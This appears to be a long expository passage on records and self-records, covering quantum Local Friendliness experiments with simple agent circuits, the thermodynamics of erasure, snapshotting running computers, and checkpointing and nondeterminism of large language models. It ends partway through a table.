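Laux and Cavalcanti took a step towards QUALL-E by building friends that act on what they observe. They programmed four agents and ran them on IBM's `ibm_marrakesh` quantum processor.

- The *reflex agent* measures a qubit and switches on a second qubit if the result is 1.
- The *guessing agent* measures a qubit, predicts the result of a later measurement on it, and then makes that measurement.
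- The *betting agent* uses its first result to decide how much to bet that the second will be 1.
- The *always-3/4 agent* plays the same betting game but always stakes 3/4, whatever it has seen.

The betting agent's circuit works as follows.

1. A gate copies the qubit's value, 0 or 1, into the agent's first memory cell.
2. Another gate sets the stake according to that cell. The stake is 1/4 if the cell holds 0 and 3/4 if it holds 1.
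3. The circuit rotates the qubit by 60 degrees, so that a second measurement has a 75% chance of matching the first. A gate then copies the new value into a second memory cell.
4. If the second value is 1, a final gate pays 1 into the agent's wallet.

Two other qubits on the chip generate Alice's and Bob's settings only after that. With setting 1, Alice reads the first memory cell. With setting 2, the chip undoes all of the agent's steps, including the bet and the payout, and Alice measures the qubit directly.

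Laux and Cavalcanti subtract 2 from the total in the inequality, so the Local Friendliness bound is 0 and the quantum maximum is 0.828. The table gives averages over ten sets of 10,000 runs on the chip, alongside results from simulations that include IBM's estimates of the chip's noise.

| Agent | Two-qubit gates in a reversed run | Simulation with noise | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 5 | 0.679 | 0.465 |
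| Guessing | 7 | 0.666 | 0.435 |
| Always-3/4 | 7 | 0.676 | 0.378 |
| Betting | 9 | 0.663 | 0.306 |

All four agents violated the inequality by a wide margin. Alice sometimes misreads the friend's memory, which raises the bound by four times the error rate. That rate was about 2% in separate test runs, so the corrected bound is still below 0.1.

The violation shrinks as the agents become more sophisticated, and Laux and Cavalcanti cannot completely rule out that agency itself is responsible. Noise is a much more likely explanation, because the more sophisticated agents also need more gates. The result for the always-3/4 agent supports this, because that agent ignores what it has seen and uses as many two-qubit gates as the guessing agent, yet its violation is smaller.

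The experiment has several limitations. The largest circuit uses only eight qubits, including the two used to choose the settings. The experimenters worked out the betting policy in advance, so the agent calculates no probabilities during a run. Alice's and Bob's qubits are on the same chip, but they would need to be about 1.8 kilometres apart to rule out a signal between them. The settings come from that chip too, so something else on it might influence both the settings and the results.

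### What counts as an observer

Zeng, Labib and Russo had already violated a Local Friendliness inequality on quantum computers, with friends that were larger but did less. They measure how much a friend resembles an observer by its *branch factor*, which is the number of basic operations needed to swap the friend's "saw 0" and "saw 1" states minus the number needed to tell them apart. A two-qubit gate counts as two operations.

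If a friend has a large branch factor, it is easy to see which result the friend recorded but hard to show that the friend was in a superposition, as with everyday objects. For example, a friend might be made of 17 qubits that are all 0 or all 1. Swapping its two states takes 17 operations and telling them apart takes one, so its branch factor is 16, the highest in their experiments. A photon's path has a branch factor of 0.

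But a friend with a branch factor of 16 may do nothing with its 17 copies of one bit. Laux and Cavalcanti instead define an observer by what it does, following a standard AI textbook in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. This definition is also broad, since a thermostat satisfies it. Some relational interpretations are broader still and count any physical system that interacts in the right way as an observer, so under them the photon experiments already included observers.

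Bong's team point out that a violation shows either that Local Friendliness is false or that the kind of friend tested is not an observer. The second conclusion becomes harder to defend as the friend becomes more capable. The violations could also stop at some level of the friend's size or ability, which would be evidence of new physics and might reveal what an observer is.

### A record that leaves no trace

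The experiments also bear on self-records, whether or not the agents count as observers. The betting agent's first memory cell determined its stake in every run, because the chip generated Alice's setting only after the agent had finished. In about half of the runs, the reversal then removed both the record and the bet based on it. Laux and Cavalcanti could judge the agents' decisions only from the other runs, since a reversed agent has no completed bet to examine.

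The removal was imperfect on the chip. Without the subtraction, the betting agent's total was 2.31, between the 1.41 expected if its record had survived and the 2.83 expected from a perfect reversal. Some of the shortfall may come from other noise. In principle, though, a record can exist, guide an action and then disappear without trace, so an agent that has no memory of an observation cannot conclude that it never made one.

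Nobody else can keep the missing result for the agent. A copy in Alice's notebook would spoil the interference, and the no-cloning theorem prevents her from backing up the laboratory's unknown quantum state. By contrast, a technician restoring an ordinary computer to an earlier state can first copy its current memory to another disk.

Researchers still dispute whether the erased record ever held one definite value. Breuer's argument about subjective decoherence implies that the agent could not have settled this by examining its own state before the reversal. Steane argues that one can consistently assume a single definite result whenever some trace of it lasts forever. Most everyday observations probably leave such traces, because light and heat carry information about them into the surroundings. An AI running on an ordinary computer also leaves such traces, so nobody could reverse its memory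 in this way even if its program were as capable as QUALL-E.

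## What it costs in heat and memory to keep a record of oneself

The quantum agents' records could disappear without trace because the experimenters ran every step backwards. Ordinary computers clear old records by overwriting them, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit. This limit, the *Landauer bound*, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. Rolf Landauer proposed it in 1961, and it became the standard explanation of why nobody can violate the laws of thermodynamics by tracking molecules.

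### Entropy and Maxwell's demon

The *entropy* of a system measures how many physical states fit its large-scale description, such as its temperature and volume. If *W* equally likely states fit, the entropy is k ln *W*, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Doubling *W* adds k ln 2 to the entropy, and it then takes one more bit to specify the system's exact state. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy does not decrease, apart from chance fluctuations.

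Maxwell imagined a tiny being, now called *Maxwell's demon*, that guards a door between two halves of a box of gas. The demon lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, which makes one half hot and the other cold. Entropy falls, although the demon does no work on the gas.

In 1929, Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a box containing a single molecule.

1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box.
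2. It finds out which half the molecule is in.
3. It lets the molecule push the partition to the far end, like a piston. The molecule draws kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings and does that much work.
4. The demon removes the partition, and the box is as it was at the start.

The demon seems to have turned heat into work with no other change, which the second law forbids. Some step must therefore dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy. Most readers took Szilard to mean the measurement in step 2, although Charles Bennett points out in *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon* that Szilard's detailed mathematics places the dissipation in resetting the demon's memory. In 1951, Léon Brillouin argued that measurement dissipates the energy, because the demon needs a photon energetic enough to be distinguished from the surrounding thermal radiation.

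Landauer argued that resetting a bit to 0, whether it held 0 or 1, only moves the difference between those states elsewhere, usually into heat, because the laws of isolated systems are reversible. Bennett applied this to Maxwell's demon, whose memory holds "left" or "right" after each cycle. Clearing that memory for the next cycle takes at least as much work as the demon has gained.

The philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton proposed a demon that avoids the heat released by erasing memory. It runs one program if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right. Each program is written for a known memory state, so it can reset the memory without a general erasing operation. Bennett replies that both programs must then return to the same first instruction, which merges two logical states of the demon into one and releases as much heat as erasing a bit.

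### Copying and erasing

Bennett writes the copying of a bit *x* into a memory cell *y* as *y* := *y* + *x*. If *y* starts at 0, it ends equal to *x*. The operation *y* := *y* − *x* reverses this, so copying into blank memory merges no states and has no minimum heat output. The same subtraction can clear one of two copies with no minimum heat output, but only if the two are certain to be identical.

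If the cell already holds unknown data, the machine has to overwrite it. Suppose the memory is itself a one-molecule box, with the molecule on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. To reset it to 0, the machine removes the partition so that the molecule can move through the whole box, then compresses the gas into the left half. The compression takes kT ln 2 of work, which leaves as heat.

A different design can move the cost from erasing to measuring. Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Minimal Energy Cost of Thermodynamic Information Processing*, derive these limits on the average work:

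work to measure ≥ Δ*F* − kT(*H* − *I*)

work to erase ≥ kT*H* − Δ*F*

Here *H* is the information in the record and *I* is how much of it concerns the thing measured, both in units where one bit is ln 2. Δ*F* is the average increase in the memory's free energy, the energy available to do work, when it goes from blank to holding a result. Adding the two lines cancels *H* and Δ*F*, so measuring and erasing together require at least kT*I* of work.

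In their example, the partition divides the box unequally, and the larger compartment stands for 0. Both results are equally likely.

| Share of the box that stands for 0 | Work to measure | Work to erase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | kT ln 2 | kT ln 2 |
| 4/5 | kT ln 2 | 0 | kT ln 2 |

Erasing the unequal memory begins with moving the partition to the middle, which yields 0.22 kT of work on average. Removing the partition and compressing the gas into four-fifths of the box then takes 0.22 kT. Erasing requires no net work because storing a 1 had already required squeezing the molecule into the small compartment.

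### A machine that logs its own states

Suppose a computer with one gigabyte of working memory copies that memory into a blank log once a second. In principle, the copying need not release any heat. But each entry is out of date by the time it is recorded, and a one-terabyte log fills up in about 17 minutes.

An entry does not have to repeat the earlier entries, because they are still in the log. If each new entry copied everything, including the log so far, the data would double with each entry, and ten entries would fill the terabyte.

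When the log is full, the machine must stop logging, erase old entries, or send them elsewhere. Sending them elsewhere uses up another machine's blank memory, and the two machines then form a larger system with the same problem.

*Reversible computing* avoids some of the heat. Bennett showed how to rewrite any deterministic computation as a series of reversible steps that erase nothing, provided the program keeps a copy of its input. The reversible version need not take much more time or memory. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi studied programs that save time and space by allowing some irreversible steps. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) describes their work as trading time and space for energy.

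However, reversible computing does not provide room for the log. The machine can clear an entry without having to give off heat only while it still has an identical copy, and by the time the entry is useful, the working memory has changed. The machine could run backwards until its working memory matched the entry again and then clear the entry, but this would return it to its earlier state with no record of what had happened since.

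A deterministic machine that receives no outside input has another way to save space. Its first state fixes all the later ones, so it can recompute the later entries and clear the stored copies by subtraction, keeping only the first state and a count of the steps. If the machine does receive outside input, it must keep that too, and unpredictable input uses up more memory for as long as the machine runs.

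When an isolated machine erases memory, the heat stays inside it. Erasing a bit only moves its information into the motion of the machine's own atoms. This simplifies the machine's logical state but not its physical state, so the machine cannot keep making blank memory indefinitely.

### Zurek's demon and its records

Wojciech Zurek proposed in 1989 that the demon's records should count as part of the entropy. He defined *physical entropy* as the information the demon lacks about the system plus the length of the shortest program that can reproduce what the demon knows. According to the abstract reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), this length is usually very hard to calculate exactly but fairly easy to estimate.

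Suppose a demon has an empty record and knows nothing about 100 random bits, so it lacks 100 bits of information. After it reads the bits, it lacks none, but its shortest record of them is typically about 100 bits long. The sum of missing information and record length has hardly changed. In *Algorithmic randomness, physical entropy, measurements, and the Demon of Choice*, Zurek explains that a demon with a large blank memory can postpone erasure and the heat it generates. Until it fills up, the blank memory absorbs entropy like a very cold object.

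The shortest record can be much shorter when the demon gets a lucky result, such as 100 bits that are all 0, which can be described as "100 zeros". Zurek therefore considers a "demon of choice" that extracts work after lucky results and reverses its measurement after unlucky ones, so it never has to erase an unprofitable record.

Reversing unlucky measurements fails as a strategy because the demon's actions depend only on its own state. Each reversal blanks the demon's memory, and a blank memory makes it measure again. It then finds the same unlucky result and repeats the cycle endlessly. To do anything else, it needs a record that it has already measured. Zurek shows that erasing this record takes, on average, at least as much work as the extra work the demon gains.

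### Memory that does not help prediction

A memory can also waste energy before anyone erases it. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) considers a system that responds to a changing signal, such as a molecule in a fluctuating environment. The paper defines "nostalgia" as the information the system's state holds about the signal's present value minus the information it holds about the next value. This is the part of the memory that does not help prediction. The average work lost when the signal changes equals kT ln 2 for each bit of nostalgia.

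Suppose the signal is a bit and the system's state always matches it. If a fair coin sets the signal anew at each step, the system has one bit of memory and no predictive power, so it loses kT ln 2 per step. If the signal instead keeps its value nine times in ten, the memory has 0.53 bits of predictive power, and the loss falls to 0.47 kT ln 2. The nostalgia, which is the memory without predictive power, adds up over the steps and increases the minimum heat given by Landauer's principle.

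The proof assumes that the system does not influence the signal, so it can apply to a component that passively monitors the rest of a machine, but not to one whose records also affect the machine's behavior, as many self-records do.

### Why a perfect measurement would cost an unlimited amount

So far, we have assumed that the memory starts out perfectly blank. Knowing that it is blank is the same kind of starting information that a classical observer needed to learn about another particle. Preparing a quantum instrument in a blank state takes resources, and the third law of thermodynamics rules out cooling anything to absolute zero with a finite amount of them. A real instrument therefore always has some chance of starting in the wrong state.

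In *Ideal Projective Measurements Have Infinite Resource Costs*, Guryanova, Friis and Huber (2018) list three properties of a perfect quantum measurement: the readings have the right probabilities, the reading always matches the object's state afterwards, and the measurement leaves the probabilities for the measured quantity unchanged. They prove that the match can never be perfect with finite energy, time and complexity. A measurement with these limits can have either of the other two properties, but not both for every possible state of the object.

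Near-perfect measurements can require few resources. Consider an instrument made of a single qubit at thermal equilibrium, whose two states differ in energy by 5kT. In the best measurement that keeps the right probabilities, the reading fails to match the object about once in 150 times. An instrument made of three such qubits fails only about once in 7,500 times, according to the formula that Guryanova and colleagues derive. The resources needed grow without limit only as the error rate approaches zero.

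Some measurements require a lot of energy for another reason. *Universal tradeoff relations between resource cost and irreversibility of channels* (2025) derives an energy requirement for measuring any quantity that is incompatible with the system's energy, and this requirement also becomes infinite at zero error. One such measurement is testing whether a qubit is in the superposition |+⟩ when |0⟩ and |1⟩ have different energies.

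Physicists analyzing quantum engines now usually count both the energy change caused by a measurement and the energy needed to reset the instrument's register, as *Zeno-Assisted Quantum Heat Engines* (2026) does. In practice, the total is likely to be far above the Landauer bound. *Impact of Information on Quantum Heat Engines* (2025) explains that a measurement has to move a large pointer, which takes work that typically grows with the pointer's mass.

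*The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) treats the Landauer cost of fitting a line to data as a minimum, then considers an additional *mismatch cost*, which arises when a device built to be efficient for one mix of inputs receives a different mix.

### Norton's criticism

Norton rejects much of this theory. He and Earman argue that if the demon is an ordinary physical system, the second law already applies to it, and talk of information adds nothing. If the second law does not apply to it, the theory needs a new principle connecting information with entropy, and nobody has given independent reasons to believe one. Bennett accepts that this objection has merit, but thinks Landauer's principle is still useful for teaching because it corrects the belief that every act of processing information must release some minimum amount of heat.

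Norton (2025), in *Too Good to be True*, replies that thermal fluctuations make this belief correct. The particles in a molecular device constantly jiggle, so a finished step can undo itself. If finishing a step creates entropy Δ*S*, the device is e^(Δ*S*/k) times as likely to be in the finished state as in the original one. An entropy increase of k ln 2 gives odds of only two to one. Odds of twenty to one take about 3k, more than four times as much. On this view, even copying into blank memory creates entropy. In *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*, Norton calls this a "no-go result" for the whole field.

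Norton's other objection is that the usual formula for entropy does not apply to a memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1. He argues that it does apply to a gas molecule that is equally likely to be on the left or right, because the molecule moves back and forth between the two sides. The cell's value stays the same, so the probability expresses only our ignorance of it.

The minimum heat released by erasing a log is disputed when most of its bits have the same value. If 99 of every 100 bits are 0, the usual formula gives a minimum of 0.08 kT ln 2 per bit. Norton (2025) argues in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* that the minimum is still kT ln 2 for every bit in a symmetric memory, because one procedure must work on both values and leave no trace of either. Zurek would compress the log first and then erase the much shorter result. This reduces the total heat only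 if compression itself releases very little, which Norton denies.

Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, answers the objection about fluctuations with a proof that includes them. It concerns average heat, and the heat in any single run may differ wildly from the average. For a device that resets two distinguishable states to one, the entropy costs δ₁ and δ₂ must satisfy

e^(−δ₁/k) + e^(−δ₂/k) ≤ 1.

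If the two entropy increases are equal, each is at least k ln 2. A designer can reduce one to 0.1k, but the other must then be at least 2.35k. Myrvold also argues that a slow enough process can make any extra entropy increase as small as one likes. In his example, an electric field gradually pushes a charged particle to one side of a box before a partition drops.

This proof treats the field's source as outside the system and does not count the energy the source uses. That is reasonable when defining the energy needed to erase a memory. But a machine that records its complete state includes whatever controls its fields, so the proof does not establish that such a machine could run on almost no energy.

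### Experimental tests

In 2012, Antoine Bérut and colleagues erased a bit stored in the position of a microscopic bead, which a laser held in one of two neighbouring traps. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes how the average heat approaches kT ln 2 as erasure slows. Other groups have tested Landauer's principle with nanomagnets and superconducting circuits, and *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) reports that a quantum version holds for a single trapped ion. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reports an experiment in which erasing an unequal memory took less than kT ln 2 of work, which supports Sagawa and Ueda's prediction.

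These results confirm the predicted averages for the memory itself, but they do not settle the dispute with Norton, because the lasers and control equipment use far more energy than the bead releases. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure*, a 2025 paper, rejects the view that erasure is what stops the demon.

Most of these experiments used devices unlike ordinary computer memory. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) tested a silicon cell of the type used in a computer's main memory, which stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. Their cell was sensitive enough to count single electrons. Even when they erased it extremely slowly, the heat stayed above the Landauer bound.

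The capacitor has only one resting charge at any given voltage, whereas a bead with two traps can sit in either one at equilibrium. A cell holding a 0 or a 1 is therefore out of equilibrium as soon as the voltage returns to its middle value. When the next erasure begins, charge rushes in or out and releases heat, however slowly the experimenters change the voltage afterwards.

### The price of a terabyte and of a gram of silicon

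Erasing a terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) at 300 kelvin releases at least 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules of heat, enough energy to lift a milligram by about two millimetres. The table compares this minimum with rougher estimates for the same amount of data.

| Basis of the estimate | Heat to erase a terabyte, in joules |
|---|---|
| Landauer bound | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Laboratory cell of Shimizu and colleagues | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
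| Norton's fluctuation cost, at odds of a trillion to one per bit | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Typical commercial capacitor | 0.04 |

The laboratory figure follows from the formula that Shimizu and colleagues confirmed, at a setting where about one erasure in 600 fails. The commercial figure assumes a capacitor of 10 femtofarads charged to one volt and leaves out the surrounding wires and circuits. It is nearly two million times the Landauer bound but still tiny. Even if Norton is right about fluctuations, heat is no obstacle to recording a computer's complete logical state.

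The physical state is much larger. A record of the 7 × 10²² bits of microscopic detail in a gram of silicon would fill about nine billion one-terabyte drives. Erasing that record would release at least 200 joules of heat, the energy a ten-watt lamp uses in 20 seconds. These figures apply only to perfectly distinguishable states, since no record can capture an unknown superposition.

The 200 joules needed for the record can be supplied, but the gram of silicon has too little room to store the record. The gram's microscopic detail comes to about 3.3 bits per atom, so storing one bit per atom would take more than three grams of silicon, whose atoms would also be in motion. If the 200 joules stayed in the original gram, they would heat it by more than 200 degrees and make the record badly out of date. Cooling the silicon would leave less to record, but the third law of thermodynamics prevents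 anyone from removing all of the disorder.

A complete self-record therefore requires the machine to give off heat, but that rules one out only if the record must be perfectly reliable or the machine must keep making new records with nowhere outside itself to put the waste heat.

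## How a running computer saves its own state

Copying a running computer's bits is difficult because they keep changing during the copying and because the copying program is part of what it has to copy, not because of heat or storage space. Engineers deal with this by making a *snapshot*, a consistent copy of the machine's logical state as of one moment. A *checkpoint* is a snapshot saved so that the program can resume from it.

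Suppose a program keeps two accounts on separate pages of memory, the fixed-size blocks in which a computer manages memory. Page 1 holds 70 coins and page 2 holds 30. A copier reads page 1 and records 70. The program then moves 20 coins from page 1 to page 2, and the copier reads page 2 and records 50. The copy shows 120 coins, although there were never more than 100.

### Pausing everything: hibernation

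The simplest remedy is to stop the program while copying its state. A computer does this when it *hibernates*, that is, saves its memory to disk, switches off and later resumes where it stopped. The Linux kernel, the core program of the operating system, does this work.

1. The kernel stops all other programs and quiets the devices.
2. It stores the processor's working values in memory, then copies every page in use to a free page.
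3. It restarts the disk and writes the copy, called the *image*, to it.
4. The machine switches off.

The kernel cannot skip step 2 and write its memory straight to disk. The software that runs the disk is part of the kernel, and its working data change with every block it writes, so the image would mix data from different moments during the save. The copy in the free pages does not change while the kernel writes it to disk. Because the copy needs room too, the image can take up at most half of the memory. A machine with 16 gigabytes can save about 8, and if its programs are using more, the kernel first has to free some, for example by dropping copies of files that it can read from disk again.

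The kernel marks the pages that hold the image and excludes them, since the image would otherwise have to contain a copy of itself. Like the eight-bit machine's record, the image describes the state just before the copying, so it does not conflict with Breuer's theorem about present states.

Resuming has a similar problem. The machine starts a fresh kernel, which reads the image from disk. If the kernel put each page straight back in its old place, it would overwrite itself before it finished. It therefore loads the image into unused memory, then moves everything into place in one uninterrupted step. The Linux kernel's *Documentation for userland software suspend interface* lists this step as a separate command, which fails if the kernel does not yet have the image.

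The kernel makes the snapshot while carrying out a command, so a restored machine resumes partway through that command. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the command then finishes a second time. It returns 1 after creating the snapshot and 0 after restoring it. The snapshot is the same in both cases, so the number that distinguishes them has to come from outside it. Without that number, a clock, or some other outside signal, the machine could not detect that it had been off.

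### Copying pages as they change

Pausing a program to copy its memory can take too long. *PhoenixOS* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that runs the language model Llama2-13B and uses 55 gigabytes of memory on a graphics processor. Copying that memory at 32 gigabytes per second takes at least 1.7 seconds, during which the model produces nothing.

An operating system can instead copy a program's memory while the program runs, in either of two ways.

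- With *copy-on-write*, the system intercepts the program's first attempt to change each page. It saves the old contents, then lets the change go ahead.
- With *recopying*, the system lets the program change its pages freely and lists the ones that change. At the end, it pauses the program briefly and copies those pages again.

The table shows what each method would record in the example with the two accounts.

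| Method | Page 1 | Page 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected copy | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Copy-on-write | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Recopying | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Copy-on-write saves the state at the start of copying, and recopying saves the state at the end. Wei and colleagues count both as correct, because a checkpoint only has to match a state that the program could have reached without checkpointing. They use copy-on-write to recover from failures, where losing a few seconds of work does little harm. Recopying suits moving a program to another machine, because the program must continue from its latest state.

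At the end of recopying, while the program is paused, the system holds a complete and correct record of the program's *present* logical state. Breuer's theorem allows this because the record is outside the program, and the system has not recorded itself. As soon as the program resumes, the record describes a past state.

### Several machines without a common clock

Many programs run on several computers at once. Without a shared clock, the computers cannot all record their states at the same instant, and some messages may still be in transit between them. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) compares the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds in several shots that cannot all be taken at the same moment.

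The Chandy-Lamport algorithm assumes that every message arrives, and that messages from one computer to another arrive in the order they were sent. It uses a message called a *marker*, which does not affect the program's own work.

1. Any computer can begin by recording its own state. Before sending anything else, it sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels.
2. If a computer receives a marker before it has recorded its state, it does so immediately. It records the channel that the marker came through as empty, then sends out markers of its own.
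3. If a computer receives a marker after it has recorded its state, it records the contents of that channel. These are the messages that came through the channel after the computer recorded its state and before the marker arrived.

Suppose computer P holds 70 coins and computer Q holds 30. P records that it has 70 and sends a marker to Q. The following happens before the marker arrives.

| Event | P | On the way to Q | Q | On the way to P |
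|---|---|---|---|---|
| P records its state | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| P sends 10 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Q sends 5 | 60 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| P receives the 5 | 65 | 10 | 25 | 0 |

The marker now reaches Q, ahead of the 10 coins. Q records its 25 coins, records the channel from P as empty, and sends a marker back. When that marker arrives, P records the channel from Q as containing the 5 coins. The complete snapshot is

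P: 70, on the way to Q: 0, Q: 25, on the way to P: 5.

The total is correct, but this state matches no row of the table. It never occurred, because P had already sent its 10 coins by the time Q was down to 25.

This state could have occurred, though. If Q had sent its 5 coins before P sent its 10, the system would have passed through it and then reached the states in the last two rows as before. Neither computer could have detected the difference, because neither payment depended on the other.

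Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could always have gone from its state at the start of the recording to the snapshot, and from the snapshot to its state at the end. An event is "early" if it happens before its computer records its state, and "late" otherwise. If a late event comes immediately before an early one, the two must be on different computers. The early event also cannot be the arrival of a message sent by the late one, because that message would travel behind a marker, which would have made the receiving computer record its state first. The two events can therefore swap places without changing anything else. Repeating such swaps puts all the early events first, and the snapshot is the state between the early events and the late ones.

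This makes the snapshot useful even if the system was never in the recorded state. Some conditions last forever once they arise, such as a *deadlock*, in which computers wait for each other and none can proceed. If the snapshot contains a deadlock, the real system is deadlocked by the time the recording ends.

### Von Neumann's passive description

John von Neumann met a similar problem when he designed his self-reproducing machine, a pattern of active cells in a grid. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he writes the plan of a machine as a row of cells. The plan needs a number for each of the machine's cells, plus six more numbers and some punctuation. For a machine of ten by ten cells, the plan takes at least 212 cells and cannot fit inside the machine, so von Neumann attached it to the outside. The machine builds a new machine from the plan, then copies the plan and attaches the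 copy to the new machine.

He asked why the machine could not copy itself directly, without a plan. To learn a cell's state, the copier has to stimulate the cell and watch its reaction. A cell in a working machine might pass the stimulus on and change other cells, but copying requires "an unchanging original". The plan's cells are passive, so reading one does not affect the others.

Each snapshot method also provides an unchanging original to copy. Hibernation stops the machine, and copy-on-write keeps the old version of each page until the system has saved it. Ordinary memory can also be read without disturbing its contents, as von Neumann wanted for his plan. Reading a cell of main memory drains its charge, but the chip immediately writes the same bit back, and no other cell reacts.

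Von Neumann thought it very likely that a general method for copying active machines without a blueprint would lead to logical contradictions. He did not prove this, and hibernation shows that no contradiction arises in a machine with readable memory and enough free space. His guess may still hold for machines that a copier can examine only by making them react, and some hardware is designed to prevent its memory from being read.

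### Where each record is and what it leaves out

| Method | Location of the record | Moment it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibernation | Free memory, then disk | Just before the copying | The image itself |
| Copy-on-write | Outside the program | Start of the copying | The system that does the copying |
| Recopying | Outside the program | End of the copying | The system that does the copying |
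| Chandy and Lamport | Each computer's own notes, combined later | A possible state between start and end | The markers and the notes |

All four methods therefore leave out at least part of the recording process. They also record only the logical state, and the no-cloning theorem does not prevent this.

### What an AI checkpoint contains

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Its *weights*, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint for resuming the training has four main parts:

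- the weights;
- the optimiser's values, which in the common method AdamW are two running averages for each weight;
- the state of the random-number generator, which affects choices such as the order of the training examples;
- the current position in the training data.

Without the running averages, the next adjustments to the weights would be different. Without the position in the data, training might repeat some examples and skip others.

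A checkpoint of a conversation needs the weights too, but they no longer change, so one copy can serve any number of conversations. The part specific to the conversation is mostly the *cache*, which stores intermediate results for each earlier token so that the model doesn't have to recompute them before producing the next token. The checkpoint also includes the settings and random-number state of the *sampler*, which picks each new token using the model's probabilities.

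Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2025, has 235 billion parameters and 94 layers. For each token, every layer stores four "keys" and four "values" of 128 numbers each. That makes 94 × 8 × 128 = 96,256 numbers per token, or about 193 kilobytes at two bytes per number.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) count 16 bytes of memory per parameter when training with AdamW. Four of these bytes hold the gradient, which is recomputed at each step, so a checkpoint saved between steps needs only 12 bytes per parameter.

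| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| Weights, at 2 bytes each | 470 gigabytes |
| Weights and optimiser values for training, at 12 bytes per parameter | 2.8 terabytes |
| Cache for a conversation of 100,000 tokens | 19 gigabytes |
| The same 100,000 tokens, at 18 bits each | 0.2 megabytes |
| Sampler or random-number state | A few kilobytes at most |

The cache is about 85,000 times as large as the tokens it comes from, but the tokens and the weights determine it, apart from small rounding differences. An operator can therefore save only the tokens and recompute the cache later.

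### Saving programs on graphics processors

Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs). To save a running program, rather than just its weights or text, a system has to copy the GPU's state together with the main processor's. *CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) pauses everything to do this.

1. Their tool blocks new commands to the GPU and waits for the current ones to finish.
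2. It suspends the rest of the program.
3. The GPU's driver copies the GPU's state into main memory.
4. The tool saves the whole program, which now includes the GPU's state, to disk.

Suspending only the GPU would not be enough, because some programs restart GPU tasks that stop responding. Such a program might restart tasks that were paused to take its own snapshot.

On an H100 GPU, saving a training run of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model took 77 seconds and restoring it took 39. The contents of the GPU's memory made up 97% of the saved data.

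Faster methods copy memory while the GPU works, or copy less of it. GPUs lack the hardware that lets an operating system track which memory pages have changed, so Wei and colleagues predict which memory each GPU task will change from the instructions that launch it, and check the predictions as the task runs. When they moved a running Llama2-13B to another machine, this cut the interruption from 9.8 seconds to 2.3. *GPU Checkpoint/Restore Made Fast and Lightweight* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GCR system saves a GPU's state in 72% less time than NVIDIA's tool. Storing only the changes since the last checkpoint made GCR's files 87% smaller.

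In notebooks, where people run code one piece at a time, *LooseLeaf* (2026) restores only the data that the next piece needs. This takes a median of 0.71 seconds, while the paper estimates that restoring the whole session with GCR would take 2.50 seconds.

Operators of AI services often leave conversations out of the saved state. Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo*, studied an NVIDIA cluster whose model-serving programs restarted 5,762 times in 18 weeks, usually taking several minutes to recover. Their system takes a snapshot before a program receives its first request, so the snapshot contains no conversations. In most failures, only the program crashes and the GPU keeps working. A separate process then preserves the weights in the GPU's memory, and a standby program takes over within seven seconds.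 The standby program recomputes the interrupted conversations from their text. *Concordia* (2026) also saves the cache, and recovers from a GPU failure in about 1.5 seconds when the cache is small (33.6 megabytes).

These snapshots depend on the hardware. *SOMA* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's tool can restore a program only on the same type of chip, and *Foundry* (2026) reports that the tool does not yet work for models spread over several GPUs. A model's weights and the text of a conversation are much easier to move because they contain no information about the machine that ran the model.

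### Why restored and repeated runs diverge

A deterministic machine that resumes from a complete snapshot and receives the same later inputs should do exactly what it would have done without the interruption. AI systems often don't, partly because of rounding. A calculator that keeps three significant digits computes (1000 + 4) + 4 as 1000, because it rounds away each 4, but it computes 1000 + (4 + 4) as 1010. GPUs round in a similar way, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

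Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order changes. A server processes requests from many users together in a *batch*, and the GPU splits its sums differently for batches of different sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

To measure the effect, the lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The sampler always chose the most probable token, so it used no random numbers. The model still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

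Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that two runs often share hundreds of tokens, but once one token differs, the rest of the text soon does too, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

More precise numbers make such changes rarer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared a small model's choices over 32,640 steps when it processed a text alone and when it processed the text in a batch of 32.

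| Number format | Bits of precision | Steps at which the chosen token changed |
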